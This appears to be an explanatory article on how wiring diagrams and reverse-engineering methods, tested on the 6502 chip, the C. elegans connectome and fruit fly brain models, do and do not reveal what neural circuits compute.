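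The full adder shows how such an analysis can proceed. Designers build chips from a library of standard cells, small circuits such as gates that they use again and again. The analyst works out each type of cell once, and image-processing software then finds the other copies. Suppose this yields the following fragment, in which the analyst has given the wires arbitrary names:

g1 = NAND(p, q)

g2 = NAND(p, g1)

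g3 = NAND(q, g1)

g4 = NAND(g2, g3)

g5 = NAND(g4, r)

g6 = NAND(g4, g5)

g7 = NAND(r, g5)

g8 = NAND(g6, g7)

g9 = NAND(g1, g5)

To cut out a subcircuit, the analyst, or more likely a program, picks a wire and traces it back through the gates until only a few input wires remain. Both g8 and g9 trace back to p, q and r alone. Subcircuits with few inputs are convenient because a truth table with k inputs has 2ᵏ rows.

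With three inputs, each truth table has eight rows. As p, q and r run from 000 to 111 in binary order, g8 takes the values 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and g9 takes the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1.

**Matching known functions.** There are 256 possible truth tables for three inputs. The program compares the truth tables of g8 and g9 with a library and finds that g8 is a three-way xor and g9 is a majority function. For many functions, it would have to try the inputs in different orders, which takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Fyrbiak and colleagues cite a template-based method that avoids this search. The order doesn't matter here because swapping the inputs of an xor or majority function doesn't change its output. For the same reason, the truth tables can't be used to tell which input is the carry. Still, an xor and a majority of the same three wires strongly suggest a full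 adder.

**Grouping bits into words.** Suppose the program finds four copies of this pattern, with the majority output of each feeding the next. The connecting wires must be the carries, and their direction gives the order of the columns. Each column has two other inputs, one from each number, but the analyst cannot tell from the adder alone which bit belongs to which number. Tracing the wires back to where the numbers are stored usually settles this.

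The analyst can then prove that the whole chain adds. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the input bits of column i, sᵢ is its sum and cᵢ is the carry it receives, each column satisfies

2cᵢ₊₁ + sᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ

Multiply the equation for column i by 2ⁱ and add up all n columns. Every carry between two columns then appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

2ⁿcₙ + S = A + B + c₀

where A, B and S are the numbers that the bits represent. The proof is the same for 4 columns or 64, so nobody has to run through the astronomical number of possible inputs.

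A storage cell holds a bit until a control signal makes it load a new one. Four cells that share a control signal and feed corresponding columns of the adder probably form a register. If the adder's output also returns to this register, the circuit can keep a running total.

Other storage cells hold the controller's state, which determines when the register loads a new value. The analyst can work out how the controller behaves by computing the next state for every combination of its stored bits and inputs. Two stored bits and one input give only eight combinations. A diagram of these transitions might show that the controller waits for a start signal, adds one number to the total and then waits again. Fyrbiak and colleagues cite automated methods for finding such state machines, extracting their transitions and separating control registers from those that hold data.

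Fyrbiak and colleagues stress that human analysts always take part in the procedure, and they want psychologists to study how these analysts solve problems. A circuit that performs an unfamiliar function would match nothing in the library, so the analyst would have a correct truth table but not know what the circuit is for.

The team that extracted the 6502's netlist did a similar analysis of that chip, interpreting its layout and behaviour. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* collects the results, including a description of the decoder in the nearly identical Atari version, names for all 256 instruction codes and an account of the data path's timing. The work shows that researchers can connect this chip's wiring to its functions, although it was not a blind test, because programmers already knew what the 6502's instructions did.

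The engineers' procedure uses three kinds of knowledge that the neuroscience analyses did without. First, engineers know exactly what each part does. Jonas and Kording's simulator contained the same information, but most of their analyses didn't use it, and researchers usually don't have it for neurons. Second, engineers have a library of likely functions, so they can recognise an adder when they find one. Third, they know the conventions of chip design, such as arranging bits into words and storing them in registers.

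The analyst can do this without knowing what the particular chip is for, so recovering function from a netlist depends less on theory than searching for an adder already known to be there. The analyst still starts with a theory of what chips in general are likely to do, so the method isn't purely bottom-up. Benster imagines a similar approach to the brain, in which researchers would stimulate and record from single units, then small groups and then whole modules. He points out that they may get no further than the single neuron, because nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has such a hierarchy.

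### Understanding as the ability to make small changes

There is no engineer's description of the brain to check results against. In *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, Gurushankar and Grover (2021) propose a test that would not need one. They start from Lazebnik's idea that someone who understands a system can fix it, and require that person to find the smallest set of changes that produces a desired behaviour.

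In their model, a system is a network of nodes that each compute a function at every time step. An intervention changes the function of one node at one step. The investigator receives a full description of the system and must compress it into a program of at most M bits. Given a class of desired input-output behaviours, the program must output the smallest set of interventions that achieves any one of them, or report that no set within an agreed size limit works. The program may also test a fixed number of proposals on the system.

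Someone could make the five-gate adder described earlier ignore its carry-in during one addition by changing the outputs of two gates. The second XOR gate would pass on the provisional sum unchanged, and the second AND gate would output 0. Changing only one gate would not be enough, because the carry-in affects the sum and the carry-out through different gates. Replacing the whole adder would also work, but it would change more gates than necessary and require no understanding of how they work together.

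The limit on memory also prevents a program from passing without understanding by storing the effect of every possible intervention. In one of Gurushankar and Grover's examples, a message travels along the diagonal of an N × N grid. To redirect it to the node in row i and column j, the program alters a path of |i − j| nodes leading off the diagonal. The program needs only enough memory to hold the coordinates, an amount that grows with the logarithm of N, whereas a table of all destinations would need at least N² entries.

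The definition also shows why a diagram of influences may not be enough. Gurushankar and Grover consider the brain's reward network, in which one group of cells strengthens a signal and another weakens it. The signal might depend on the difference between the two groups' activity or on their ratio, and the diagram would have the same arrows either way. But in a simplified example with two target regions, one intervention is enough if both regions receive the difference, while two may be necessary if one receives the ratio. Researchers do not yet know which functions these cells compute.

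Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no program can solve every problem of this kind. Their proof uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given nontrivial input-output behaviour. A universal reverse engineer could find the smallest set of changes that would give a system that behaviour. This set would be empty exactly when the system already had the behaviour, so the reverse engineer would solve a problem that Rice's theorem shows to be unsolvable.

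This result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the proof concerns networks whose nodes can store infinitely many values, while a chip like the 6502 has finitely many states. The proof also rules out only a method that works for every system in the class, and Gurushankar and Grover solve several small examples. A more practical limitation is that the definition makes understanding relative to a chosen set of goals. Someone might know how to suppress an addiction with the fewest possible interventions and still be unable to change anything else about the network.

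### What later work has made of the study

Jonas told Communications of the ACM that he hoped to extend the analysis to much larger processor designs such as RISC-V. That would be a good test of whether newer methods can recover the hierarchy that the classic ones missed. Some later arguments have instead relied on the original results. Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, extends the lesson to language models without new chip experiments. Seol argues that if complete knowledge of 3,510 transistors is not enough to interpret a chip, adding the complexity of GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters, cannot help.

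However, engineers understand the 6502, even though a particular set of analyses failed to explain it. The proof for a chain of adders also shows that a system's size is an unreliable guide to how hard it is to interpret. Language models may well be harder to interpret than chips, but a better reason than size to expect this is that no engineer assembled their computations from a library of familiar parts. Seol's conclusion that the study lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which roles is better supported.

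The study supports a narrower claim than the one Seol extends to language models. Even a complete record of a system's wiring and activity may not yield a functional description if researchers rely on standard analyses that ignore what each part does and what the system might plausibly compute. These analyses can also produce false findings that look just like true ones, and collecting more of the same data does not necessarily help researchers tell them apart.

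## What the wiring diagram of C. elegans does and does not predict

A connectome is a weaker starting point than the 6502's netlist because the rules that individual neurons follow are mostly unknown. The worm *C. elegans* is the best animal for testing how much this matters. It has so few neurons that researchers can recognise the same cell in different animals. They have had its wiring diagram since 1986 and can now compare it with the signals that pass between its neurons.

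### Mapping the worm

White, Southgate and colleagues described the wiring of the hermaphrodite, the more common of the worm's two sexes, in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986). It has 302 neurons, which they sorted into 118 classes by shape and connections. A typical animal has about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass directly between two cells. Emmons (2015) writes in *The beginning of connectomics* that this was the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal, and that it was part of a programme to learn how genes determine the structure of a nervous system.

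To make the map, White and colleagues cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photographed the slices through an electron microscope and followed the nerve fibres through about 8,000 prints, mostly by hand. They recorded each synapse twice, once for each partner, and rechecked any that appeared only once. The map joins overlapping pieces from several animals, one of them a male. It had a major gap in the ventral cord, the nerve along the worm's belly. Varshney, Chen and colleagues set out to fill this gap in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011).

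White and colleagues did not expect the wiring to match the functional connections exactly. Some peptides, small protein-like molecules that neurons release, seemed to act over considerable distances, and an electron micrograph would not show where they went.

### Finding circuits with the map

A worm backs up when touched lightly on the head and moves forward when touched lightly on the tail. In *The neural circuit for touch sensitivity in Caenorhabditis elegans*, Chalfie, Sulston and colleagues (1985) used the reconstructions to trace the pathways from six touch receptors to 69 motor neurons through five pairs of interneurons, which lie between sensory and motor neurons. They then killed the precursors of particular cells with a laser and tested the animals' responses. They found that two pathways carry the response to touch at the front and one carries the response to touch at the rear.

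Neither the wiring diagram nor lesions would have been enough alone. The touch receptors also have synapses onto many cells that probably play no part in the movement, and the wiring doesn't show which ones those are. Without the diagram, researchers using lesions would have had to search among 302 single neurons and 45,451 pairs. The diagram narrowed the search to a few candidates, each with a predicted role. Wicks and Rankin (1995), in *Integration of mechanosensory stimuli in Caenorhabditis elegans*, later started from the same circuit to find the neurons behind the worm's withdrawal from a tap.

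Yan and colleagues (2017), in *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome*, asked whether the wiring could pick out important neurons without a hypothesis about each one. They used control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs, and treated the worm as a linear system:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Here x is the activity of every neuron and muscle, A is the wiring, u is the input to the touch receptors and y is the activity of the muscles. The number of muscles that the input can control independently is the rank of the matrix [CB, CAB, CA²B, …], which is its largest number of linearly independent columns. If deleting a neuron from A lowers this number, the theory predicts that the neuron matters for locomotion. The synaptic strengths are unknown, but this matters little because for almost all strengths the rank depends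 only on which connections exist.

The analysis picked out 12 classes of neuron. Earlier lesion experiments had already linked most of them to locomotion, but nobody had characterised one of them, PDB. When Yan and colleagues killed it, the worms lost their normal bias between bending towards the back and towards the belly. The theory also correctly predicted that, within a single class of motor neurons, killing DD4 or DD5 would affect movement and killing DD2 or DD3 would not. These results are strong evidence that wiring carries information about function. But the theory predicted only that killing PDB would affect movement, and the experiment was needed to find out what the effect was.

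*Dissection of a sensorimotor circuit underlying pathogen aversion in C. elegans* reports a similar success with a simulation that accurately predicted which neurons the worm needs to avoid a pathogen and a repellent odour. The paper includes the caveat that the real neural dynamics may be quite different from those in the simulation. A model can correctly predict which cells are necessary even if it is wrong about what those cells do.

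### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome doesn't reliably show whether a synapse excites or inhibits. Suppose neuron A excites C directly and also excites B, which has a synapse onto C. If B excites C, the two routes reinforce each other, but if B inhibits C, they may cancel. Each synapse of unknown sign doubles the number of circuits the diagram could describe. Identifying the transmitter doesn't always help, because its effect depends on the receiving cell. For example, acetylcholine often excites neurons, but when the worm's SAAD neurons release it onto the OLL neurons, it inhibits them through one of their receptors.

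The strength of a connection is also uncertain. Modellers often estimate it from the number of synapses, but Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* that even a simple count is ambiguous. A neuron with many outgoing connections may have a strong influence because it reaches many cells, or a weak one because its output is spread among them.

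Even a modeller who knew the sign and strength of every connection would need to know how each cell responds over time. For example, two neurons that receive steady input and inhibit each other can behave differently with the same wiring. If each becomes less responsive after a period of activity, they can alternate, which would be useful for producing a rhythm. If neither does, whichever becomes active first may keep the other silent indefinitely, which would be useful for holding a decision.

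These properties can also change within one animal. Neuromodulators are chemicals that alter how neurons respond or how strongly their synapses act. Bargmann and Marder (2013), in *From the connectome to brain function*, argue from well-studied invertebrate circuits that neuromodulation and parallel pathways allow one connectome to support several functional circuits. The diagram shows every wired route, but the animal's chemical state helps determine which ones work at a given moment. Someone who reads the diagram as a single circuit will predict signals along routes that are inactive at the time. An experiment on a well-fed worm may also miss a route that matters only when the worm is hungry. The neuron AVD, for instance, is active when a worm backs away from a stimulus but not when it backs up spontaneously, though its synapses are presumably the same both times.

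Finally, some signals don't use synapses. Neurons release peptides and monoamines (such as dopamine and serotonin) that spread through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with a suitable receptor. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) maps the likely routes of the monoamines and some of the peptides, and reports that this signalling occurs mostly between neurons that aren't connected by synapses.

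Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, made a much fuller map of peptide connections. They counted a connection from one neuron to another if the first produces a peptide, the second produces a receptor that responds to it, and their fibres are close enough for the peptide to travel between them. They took the 92 peptide-receptor combinations from laboratory tests and used measurements of gene activity in each type of neuron to infer which neurons produce each peptide and receptor. Even when they required both neurons to have fibres in the same bundle, the map contained 34 percent of all possible connections, compared with 2.5 percent for synapses.

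A worm dies without its two CAN neurons, but they have no chemical synapses, so someone with only the wiring diagram might think they are unimportant. On the peptide map, they have many incoming and outgoing connections.

However, the map shows only where peptides could carry signals, because the data behind it don't include measurements of signaling. It also does little to predict which routes matter, since it marks a third of all possible routes as open. Many neurons that could communicate by peptide are also connected by synapses. The paper stresses that only about 5 percent of the peptide connections coincide with a synaptic one, but these 1,522 shared connections make up about two thirds of the worm's roughly 2,300 synaptic connections. When one neuron in such a pair affects the other, the two maps together don't show whether the synapse or the peptide was responsible.

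### Comparing the wiring with activity

Researchers could already record many of the worm's neurons at once, but they had trouble telling which was which. In 2021, Yemini and colleagues published NeuroPAL, a strain of worm whose neurons are colour-coded so that researchers can identify them. The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* reports that researchers found no correlation between the labelled recordings and the connectome. An independent team reproduced the finding the next year. Some neuroscientists could not believe the result, while others saw it as the natural difference between hardware and software.

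An accurate wiring diagram can still be a poor predictor of which neurons have correlated activity. Two neurons with no synapse between them will be correlated if a third drives both, much as the 6502's clock coordinated unrelated transistors. A strong synapse will also not show up in the correlations if the neuron that sends signals through it stays quiet.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, avoided these problems by activating neurons directly. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and also contain a calcium indicator. They held each worm still for up to 40 minutes and activated one neuron every 30 seconds while filming the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, or 66 percent of the possible pairs in the head.

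Randi and colleagues classified 1,310 of these pairs, or about 6 percent, as functionally connected because the second neuron responded reliably enough. They set the threshold so that no more than about 5 percent of the accepted pairs should be false discoveries. Many pairs passed neither this test nor a separate test for reliable non-response, so 6 percent is a lower bound. A functional connection may be indirect, with the signal passing through other neurons.

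Pairs of neurons with a direct synaptic connection were more likely to be functionally connected than other pairs, and the likelihood fell as the shortest wired path grew longer. But in a large fraction of the directly wired pairs, one neuron consistently failed to respond to the other.

A synapse count describes only the direct route between two neurons, whereas the atlas measures the effect of all routes together. For a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, using synapse counts for the strengths and gene activity for the signs. The pairs that should have had large responses did tend to have larger ones. As a prediction of the size of every response, though, the simulation failed. The measure of fit was

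R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average response)

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so it did worse than ignoring the wiring and predicting the average.

The model may have fit poorly because the strengths and signs of its connections were wrong, so Randi and colleagues fitted both to the measurements, without allowing any connection that the connectome lacks. The fit improved but remained poor. Either some signals were travelling outside the connections in the connectome, or the model's other assumptions, such as those about timing, were also wrong.

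### Removing the wireless signals

To test the first possibility, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 worms without a working *unc-31* gene. The gene's protein helps neurons release peptides and monoamines from dense-core vesicles, the small packages that store them. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their signals fitted the wiring somewhat better, though still poorly.

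The neuron RID is the clearest example. It has only a few outgoing synapses, all weak, and the simulation predicted that activating it would have no effect on the neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. In ordinary worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants the responses shrank or disappeared. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them take two or three steps and depend on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

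Randi and colleagues then searched for other pairs that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but reliably unconnected in the mutants, and found 53. They required positive evidence of no response, because with only 18 mutants many real connections would have gone undetected by chance. The 53 pairs are candidates for purely wireless communication, and their signals travelled about as fast as the rest. They make up only 4 percent of the functional connections, but the search would miss any pair that communicates both by synapse and by peptide. Such pairs may be common, given how much the two maps overlap.

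The atlas also predicted which neurons are active together in an unstimulated worm better than the wiring did. This is good evidence that it contains information that the anatomy lacks, but the worms were immobilised. Even when free to move, the engineered strain crawls at about 0.02 millimetres per second after the drug treatment that prepares it for the experiment, compared with 0.15 for an ordinary worm. Some signals may differ in a healthy, freely moving worm.

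The atlas is itself low-level data, and inferring function from it requires outside knowledge. For example, activating the neuron AVJ excites AVD. Randi and colleagues infer that AVJ helps coordinate backward movement, which nobody had suspected. They could infer this only because earlier experiments had linked AVD to backward movement.

### Communities and hubs

A wiring diagram that doesn't predict individual responses might still show the nervous system's overall organisation. Dvali and colleagues tested this by comparing the connectome of the 188 head neurons with the network of functional connections from the atlas. They divided each network into communities, or groups of neurons with similar connection patterns, using a statistical method much like the one that sorted the 6502's transistors into types.

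| | Wiring | Measured signals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of communities | 20 | 6 |
| Neurons in each community | 1 to 20 | 17 to 47 |
| Odds that left and right partners share a community | 38 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The wiring has nearly three times as many connections, but it still had more communities when Dvali and colleagues gave the networks equal densities.

The communities could still have matched if each large signalling community had contained several whole anatomical ones. To measure the match, Dvali and colleagues used the adjusted Rand score. It considers every possible pair of neurons, of which 188 neurons give 17,578. The two divisions agree about a pair if both put the two neurons in the same community or both put them in different ones. The score then corrects for chance:

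(agreements − agreements expected by chance) / (all pairs − agreements expected by chance)

Identical divisions score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The published lists of communities contain 14,155 agreements. That is 81 percent of all pairs, which sounds high, but most pairs belong to different communities in both divisions anyway. Shuffling the neurons among communities of the same sizes would give about 13,752 agreements, so the score is

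(14,155 − 13,752) / (17,578 − 13,752) ≈ 0.105

The match is better than chance but very weak, and much of it comes from one organ. The pharynx, which pumps food into the worm, has 20 neurons with only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. These neurons form one anatomical community, and 15 of them are also grouped in a signalling community of 17 neurons. Repeating the calculation without the pharyngeal neurons lowers the score to about 0.06. Even the pharynx is less isolated in signalling than in wiring, because its signalling community has many more connections to other communities than its anatomical one does.

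The anatomical and signalling networks also have mostly different hubs. Each has a "rich club", a set of highly connected neurons that also connect densely to one another. Of the 16 neurons in the signalling network's club, only the left and right AVE neurons, which help drive backward movement, are also in the anatomical club. Across all neurons, the correlation between the number of wired connections and the number of functional ones was only 0.22.

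The result for hubs is less secure than the result for communities. A neuron's number of functional connections correlated strongly (0.71) with how often the experimenters had observed it, so some neurons may look like hubs partly because they were observed more often. Dvali and colleagues argue that the club's members have more connections than this can explain, and that some frequently observed neurons are not in the club.

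Differences of this kind would arise even if every signal travelled through the wiring. In a chain of four neurons, A to B to C to D, the two middle neurons have two wired connections each and the end neurons have one. If a signal can travel the whole chain, activating A also affects C and D, and activating B also affects D. All four neurons then have three functional connections, and the middle ones are no longer hubs. Dvali and colleagues' findings are a good reason not to read functional groups or influential neurons directly off a connectome, but they don't show how much of the signalling depends on the wiring.

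### Uninformative or insufficient

Despite these test results, knowing the wiring improves some predictions about what the neurons do. Chalfie and colleagues used it to identify the touch circuit, and Yan and colleagues used it to single out PDB. Directly wired pairs of neurons are also more likely than other pairs to respond to each other.

The evidence supports the weaker claim that the wiring alone is insufficient, because the same diagram is compatible with different patterns of signalling. The *unc-31* mutants nearly demonstrate this. They signal differently from ordinary worms, and they have the same wiring diagram if the mutation leaves their synapses in place, which the experiment did not check. Varshney and colleagues wrote in 2011 that wiring diagrams may not be sufficient for understanding a nervous system but are probably necessary.

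Randi and colleagues' poor fit also came from one particular model, so it doesn't set a limit on what the wiring can contribute. The Transmitter reports that a later model from the same laboratory, trained on part of the atlas and restricted to the worm's real connections, predicted many of the remaining responses, including some between neurons not directly connected by a synapse. The model performed poorly when the researchers scrambled the connections, which suggests that the wiring does carry information about the responses.

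## Models that combine wiring with recorded activity

A wiring diagram doesn't specify the strength, sign or timing of its connections. Recordings contain information about all three, but they don't show which neurons caused changes in which others. A connectome-constrained model uses each kind of data to fill gaps in the other. It is fitted to recorded activity, and two neurons in it can interact directly only where the connectome shows a connection.

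### A network in which most weights are zero

The simplest version describes how activity at one moment leads to activity at the next:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

Here x(t) lists the activity of every neuron at time t. u(t) is the experimenter's stimulation, such as a flash of light, and B specifies which neurons it reaches. A is a table of weights in which A(i,j) is the effect of neuron j on neuron i one step later, positive if j excites i and negative if j inhibits it.

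The modeller sets the weight A(i,j) to zero wherever the connectome has no connection from neuron j to neuron i, then fits the remaining weights to the recordings. 188 neurons have 188 × 187 = 35,156 possible connections, counting each direction separately. If the connectome shows 3,250 of them, the modeller has to estimate only about 9 percent of the weights. This helps because recordings are short and noisy, and a model with 35,000 free weights can easily fit chance patterns in the data.

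The zeros also rule out some explanations. Suppose neuron R tends to become active just after neuron Q. Q may excite R, or a third neuron, P, may excite both but take longer to affect R. If the connectome shows connections from P to both neurons but none from Q to R, the model allows only the second explanation.

One neuron can affect another indirectly even when the weight between them is zero. Suppose P affects Q with a weight of 0.5, Q affects R with a weight of 0.4, and P has no connection to R. If a flash raises P's activity by 1, Q rises by 0.5 one step later and R by 0.2 a step after that. If A is the matrix of weights, the entries of A² give the combined effect of all two-step routes, and those of A³ do the same for three-step routes. A few thousand weights can therefore account for responses between many pairs of neurons that have no direct connection.

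### Predicting the worm's responses

*Connectome-constrained latent variable models of whole-brain neural activity* (Mi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had already fitted a model of this general kind to recordings of the worm's whole brain. The model predicted the activity of neurons withheld from the fitting better than models without the wiring did. But recordings of spontaneous activity are a weak test of which neurons affect which. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (Creamer, Leifer and Pillow, 2024), from the laboratory that produced the atlas, later fitted the linear equation above to part of the atlas itself.

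They then activated each neuron in the model and compared the simulated responses with measurements from worms they had not used to fit it. The model's responses matched these measurements 92 percent as well as measurements from two groups of worms matched each other. This is a sensible standard because two groups of worms never respond identically. If the two groups agreed with a score of 0.50, for example, the model would score 0.46. The model could also infer the activity of a withheld neuron from the activity of the others.

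The model performed poorly when its connections were scrambled. Scrambling kept the number of weights the same, so having few weights does not alone explain why the model did well with the original connections. The Transmitter reports that a model without the wiring constraint also performed poorly, so the recordings alone were not enough.

The model's success seems to contradict the atlas paper, whose simulation of the wiring did worse than predicting the average response. That simulation also let signals pass through several neurons, so indirect routes cannot fully explain the difference. One difference is that the simulation took connection strengths from synapse counts, whereas Creamer and colleagues learned them from activity. But fitting the strengths to the size of each response had not been enough in the atlas paper, so the treatment of time probably matters too. Creamer gave The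 Transmitter the example of a neuron that excites its neighbour and is then silenced by it. A model fitted step by step can learn from that sequence, which is lost when the response is reduced to a single number for its size.

The scores are also not directly comparable. The atlas paper's R² penalised a model for unpredictable variation between worms, while the 92 percent is relative to how reproducible the responses were. That makes the later result look better, but it cannot account for the whole difference, because noise alone would not make a good model do worse than a constant prediction.

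Adding connections that the connectome lacks did not improve the predictions. Extra connections should have helped if signals outside the synapses caused a large share of the responses. But experiments on mutant worms showed that some responses, such as those to the neuron RID, do depend on such signals. Creamer told The Transmitter that these signals may be very important for an individual pair of neurons, and that differences between worms may hide some of their effect. The fitting procedure might also account for a peptide signal by strengthening a wired route between the same two neurons, in which case the fitted weights would not be the strengths of the synapses. One could test this by removing the peptides and checking whether the responses that the model attributes to synapses remain.

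Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, made a related criticism in The Transmitter. He thought the findings might be a significant advance, but said that the source of the causality is hidden inside the model. He suggested examining a part of the connectome with better-understood pathways, such as the sensory system.

A linear model with one fixed table of weights has other limits. It cannot have two separate stable states, which makes it a poor candidate for explaining how a worm switches between moving forward and backing up. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, describes a nonlinear model of the neurons that control this switch:

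τ dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(xᵢ) + β Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ max(xⱼ, 0)

The function fᵢ describes how neuron i behaves on its own. The second term represents gap junctions, which make the activity of two connected neurons more similar. The third represents chemical synapses, which in this model act only when the sending neuron is more active than its average. The preprint *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) reports that the model reproduces the seemingly random switching between forward and backward movement. But the model takes the recorded activity of more than a hundred other neurons as input, so some of the switching may come from the recordings.

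The connections may also change during measurement. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that the worm can learn within a one-minute trial. A table averaged over many trials may describe the general role of a group of neurons without explaining why the worm has just changed its behaviour.

### Training a fly's visual system on a task

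Researchers may have a connectome but few recordings to fit. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues asked whether knowing the system's task could replace recordings. They modelled the fruit fly's motion pathways in the part of the brain that first processes signals from the eye. This region consists of repeated columns, one for each facet of the eye, so they could combine maps of small pieces into a larger network. The network had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections.

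In the model, a neuron's voltage drifts towards a resting value unless other neurons push it up or down:

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + restᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ max(Vⱼ, 0) + input

wᵢⱼ = sign × strength of one synapse × number of synapses

The synapse counts came from the connectome, and measurements of gene activity indicated whether each connection excites or inhibits. Neurons of the same type shared a resting voltage and a time constant, which sets how quickly the voltage changes. All connections between the same two types shared a strength per synapse. These assumptions left only 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million without the connectome.

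Lappalainen and colleagues set the unknown numbers by training the network to estimate motion in video clips. A second, small network converted the neurons' activity into motion estimates. It received the activity from only one moment at a time, so it could not detect motion by comparing successive frames. The training used no recordings from flies, so existing recordings could serve as a test of the model.

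The researchers trained 50 such models and compared the best ten with the results of 26 experimental studies. Some cells in the fly respond more to light getting brighter, and others to light getting dimmer. The typical prediction across the models was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to motion in particular directions and that the cells supplying their main input do not. They made some mistakes, such as predicting that a bright flash raises the voltage of Tm4 cells when it lowers it.

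Lappalainen and colleagues then removed some of the information to see which predictions depended on it.

| Information given to the model | Brighter or dimmer | Sensitive to direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and task | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, no training on the task | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Task, connections between individual cells and their signs, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |

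Knowing only which cell types connect to each other was not enough, even when the models were also trained on the task. The trained models also did more than pick out cells whose local wiring suggested direction sensitivity. Direction sensitivity requires lopsided input from several columns, but of 19 cell types with such input, the models predicted that only 12 are sensitive to motion.

The models did not all find the same mechanism. T4c cells, which prefer upward motion in real flies, preferred upward motion in one group of models, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in a third. The first two groups had nearly the same average error on the motion task (5.297 and 5.316). Their T4c cells had opposite preferences because the responses of Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4c, were reversed. The second network, which reads the cells' responses, could presumably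 compensate by learning to treat T4c activity as a signal for the other direction. Recording from T4c in a real fly shows which group is right, and that group also has the correct responses for Mi4 and Mi9.

### Simulating a fly's brain with one free parameter

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did without training. They simulated about 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain, using the connectome for the number of synapses and predictions of each neuron's transmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits. Every neuron follows the same rule:

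dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − rest)) / 20 ms

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / 5 ms

The voltage v rests at −52 millivolts. When it reaches −45, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Each arriving spike raises the input g by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the sending neuron is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if it is inhibitory. That value is the model's only free parameter, because the others come from earlier work on flies.

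Because g fades within a few milliseconds while the voltage v responds slowly, one spike raises v by at most about 16 percent of the jump in g. A resting neuron fires only if v rises by 7 millivolts, so a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses. With fewer synapses, several spikes must arrive close together to make the neuron fire.

Shiu and colleagues first simulated activating the neurons that taste sugar. This made the motor neuron MN9 fire. MN9 helps a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube. It fired in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 when they shuffled the strengths.

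They then tested 106 cell types from the fly's feeding region by activating each one with light in living flies. The model predicted that 11 would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. Of the other 95, 4 also did. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent, but always predicting "no extension" would have been right about 87 percent of the time. The model was much better than chance at finding the types that cause extension, since 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two. Across 164 predictions of various kinds, including these 106, 91 percent agreed with experiments. Without these 106, 84 percent did.

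The simulation also led to discoveries. Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress proboscis extension in response to weak sugar but not abolish it in response to strong sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly, although the wiring alone might suggest that both would. Silencing three inhibitory neurons in the simulation allowed the second group to activate the cell too, which suggests that inhibition normally prevents this. Shiu and colleagues have not tested this explanation in flies.

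Some of the failures have a clear cause. Activating the Phantom cells makes a real fly extend its proboscis, but it does not have this effect in the simulation. Phantom appears to inhibit another inhibitory neuron, which would free the pathway to MN9 from inhibition. In the model, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so there is no inhibition to remove. The model also did not reveal the role of the Usnea cells, which seem to rely on peptides.

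Synapse counts worked well here but predicted the worm's responses badly, though the two tests were very different. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested whether a cell would respond or affect a behaviour, and they warned that their absolute firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. The worm study tested predictions of the size of every response. *Connectomes*, a review of the uses of wiring diagrams, argues that simulations like the fly's can predict the activity of populations but not of single cells, because they leave out how each neuron combines its inputs. The fly results for individual cell types suggest that this is too pessimistic for yes-or-no predictions, at least on short routes from the senses to the muscles.

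### How many recordings are enough?

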